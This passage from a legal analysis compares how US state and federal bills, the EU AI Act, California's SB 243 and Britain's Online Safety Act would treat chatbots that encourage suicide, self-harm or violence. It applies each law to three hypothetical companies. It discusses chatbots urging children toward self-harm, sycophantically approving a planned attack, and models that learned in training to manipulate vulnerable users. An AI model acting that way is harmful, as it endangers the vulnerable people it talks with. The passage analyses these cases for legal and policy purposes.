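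It is unclear how often a chatbot must do something before "the chatbot" can be said to do it. People say that a dog bites after one or two bites, but they don't say that a newspaper misspells names because it did so once last year. If a single reply is enough, every large provider knows that its chatbot behaves this way. If the behaviour must be typical, a chatbot that urges one child in 10,000 to attempt suicide might not qualify. A court would probably look for something in between, perhaps a recurring fault that the company could have fixed.

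The change of verbs matters even more for encouragement. "Solicits" means asking someone to do something, and "induces" normally means getting them to do it. A chatbot that tells a boy his plan is brave may do neither, especially if he has already made up his mind. The amended bill would cover a character that urges a child on, but probably not many sycophantic replies. It also would not have covered Sarai's messages to Chail, because he was nineteen.

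The committee's text may be easier to defend under the First Amendment. The ban on encouragement in *Melchert-Dinkel* failed even though it required intention. A federal ban on reckless encouragement would be harder to defend, although a company cannot claim all the protection a human speaker has, and Congress has more freedom to regulate what children see.

The penalty is a fine, with no prison term. A $250,000 fine is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, unless prosecutors can charge many offences. The bill does not specify whether each affected child counts as a separate offence. The conviction might matter more than the fine, since customers and insurers would notice it.

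Separately, the bill would ban companion chatbots for minors and require providers to verify users' ages, again with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation, according to the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026). The committee sent the bill to the full Senate in May, and Bill Sponsor, a legislative tracker, lists no vote or other action since. The bill would take effect 180 days after enactment.

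### Objective or effect in the EU

The EU's AI Act has banned certain practices since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a), on manipulation, covers systems that act "with the objective, or the effect" of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can violate it without wanting anyone to be harmed. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for a large company, 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more.

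The phrase makes the ban look broader than it is, because a regulator must also show all of the following:

- the system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones;
- these materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing his ability to make an informed decision;
- he makes a decision that he would not otherwise have made;
- the decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to him or someone else.

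The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the intention requirement that "effect" removed. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines reduce this problem by recognising that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it to. That fits the models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained, which learned to manipulate vulnerable simulated users. It fits ordinary sycophancy less well, because a chatbot that tells users what they already think gives poor advice but does not obviously manipulate them.

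The condition about decisions is also a serious obstacle. Unlike the English law of encouragement, Article 5(1)(a) requires the system to change what the user decides. If a chatbot had approved of a plan the user had been making for a year, a regulator would have difficulty proving that the approval changed the user's decision, as would a claimant in a negligence case.

Article 5(1)(b) may be more useful where the user is a child or has a disability. It bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again with the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour in a harmful way. It does not mention manipulative techniques or a decision the person would not otherwise have made. A regulator would still have to show that the system exploited the vulnerability, and a general tendency to agree with users may not be exploitation.

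### Precautions in California

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has no mental element in its main duty. It applies to companion chatbots, roughly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. An operator may not let such a chatbot engage with users unless the operator "maintains a protocol for preventing the production of" content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details.

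People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They have to show only that the company violated the statute and that the violation injured them, not what anyone at the company intended or knew. This makes the law much easier to apply than a rule about intention, and a company can find out in advance whether it is complying.

An operator's protocol may still be poor, and the required reports may not reveal it. From July 2027 operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they made, but not how many encouraging replies got through or how many people stopped talking after an interruption. A company could therefore make its report look good by sending a helpline number to everyone who sounded sad. The law also does not cover encouragement to hurt other people, so a chatbot that called an attack brave would not violate the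 duty about suicide content.

NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Hawaii, Iowa, Oregon and Washington introduced bills largely modelled on SB 243, which consumer advocates consider friendly to industry. Technology companies had a large part in drafting many state bills, and some of those enacted in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. A general-purpose chatbot can become someone's closest confidant even if its developer doesn't market it as a companion, so an exemption based on a product's main purpose could leave out many important conversations.

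### Britain's rules on illegal content

Britain has no offence specific to chatbots that encourage self-harm. The general offences apply only to a person who intends to encourage suicide or serious self-harm, and the offence Hall proposed for programs designed to stir up hatred has not become law. The *Online Safety Act 2023* imposes duties on companies, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company that breaches them up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

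These duties mainly cover search engines and services where users can encounter one another's content. They can therefore apply to characters that users create and share on a role-play site, but may not cover a private conversation with a stand-alone chatbot. In February 2026 the government promised to close this gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content.

Closing that gap would not remove the intention requirement. Under section 192 of the Online Safety Act 2023, a provider must treat content as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element. When a bot produced the content, the provider must consider the state of mind of "a person who may be assumed to control the bot". If that person never meant to encourage suicide, the chatbot's reply is not illegal content under the *Suicide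 Act 1961*, however dangerous it is.

The Act's duties to protect children, by contrast, apply regardless of anyone's intention. A provider must take proportionate steps to keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or serious violence away from children. Where these duties apply, a sycophantic reply to a fifteen-year-old could show that a company's safeguards are inadequate even if nobody committed an offence. The government's promise concerned illegal content, so it would not by itself extend these duties to every chatbot.

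### The three companies under each law

Several of these laws protect only minors, so in the table the user who told the app about his planned attack is assumed to be seventeen. Each law is also assumed to apply where the company operates. The answers for Tennessee are based on the bill as introduced, and those for the GUARD Act are based on the bill as amended.

| Law or bill | Malicious founder | Subscription company | Careful company | Main gap |
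|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, section 552.052 | Caught, but may be able to cure the violation | Probably not caught | Not caught | Known dangers that nobody aimed at |
| Tennessee, SB 1493 | Caught if he trained the model to encourage killing | Doubtful for encouragement, but caught for offering companionship | Caught only for offering companionship | Releasing a model after learning of a fault |
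| GUARD Act | Caught if the violence is imminent or is homicide | Possibly caught, if approval can amount to inducing | Probably not caught | Adults, and approval that induces nothing |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably caught if the character changed the user's decision | Possibly caught, if flattery counts as manipulation | Probably not caught | Users who had already decided |
| California, SB 243 | Not caught for an attack | Not caught for an attack | Not caught | Violence against others |
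| UK *Online Safety Act*, if it covers the app | Caught | Probably caught under the duties to children | Probably not caught | Stand-alone chatbots, and adults where nobody intended the encouragement |

If the user had been planning suicide instead, California's law would apply to all three companies. The malicious founder presumably has no protocol for preventing such content. The subscription company might have one that refers people to a helpline while its model continues to produce flattering replies, and a court would have to decide how effective a protocol must be to count as one. The careful company would comply if it had published its protocol.

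The new laws add least in the founder's case. He is the easiest developer to condemn, and general offences of encouragement already cover him in many places. Unlike accessory law, the Texas ban lets the state act before anyone has been hurt, but it includes a cure period and carries no criminal penalty.

The subscription company is the more important test, because a company is much more likely to tolerate a known fault than to want its users to attack people. The GUARD Act as introduced would have fitted this case best. The company's managers made the model available to the public knowing that it encouraged violence, and a prosecutor would not have had to prove that they wanted an attack. The committee left out adults and removed "encourages", so a prosecutor would now have to show that the company's conduct falls under "induces". The UK's duties to children come closest among the rules already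 in force, but they protect the seventeen-year-old only until he turns eighteen, and perhaps not at all if he uses a stand-alone chatbot.

Laws based on knowledge or recklessness also affect how companies test their models. If a company finds through thorough testing that its chatbot sometimes urges children to hurt themselves, the results are evidence against it under the GUARD Act. A company that never tests has no such record, although a jury might consider the failure to test reckless. Texas gives a defence to companies that discover violations by testing, but few companies need it because the Texas law applies only to deliberate encouragement. The defence would be more useful in a recklessness offence, provided that it covered only companies that acted promptly on what they found. It would then not protect the subscription company, which commissioned the research, read the report and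 released the model.
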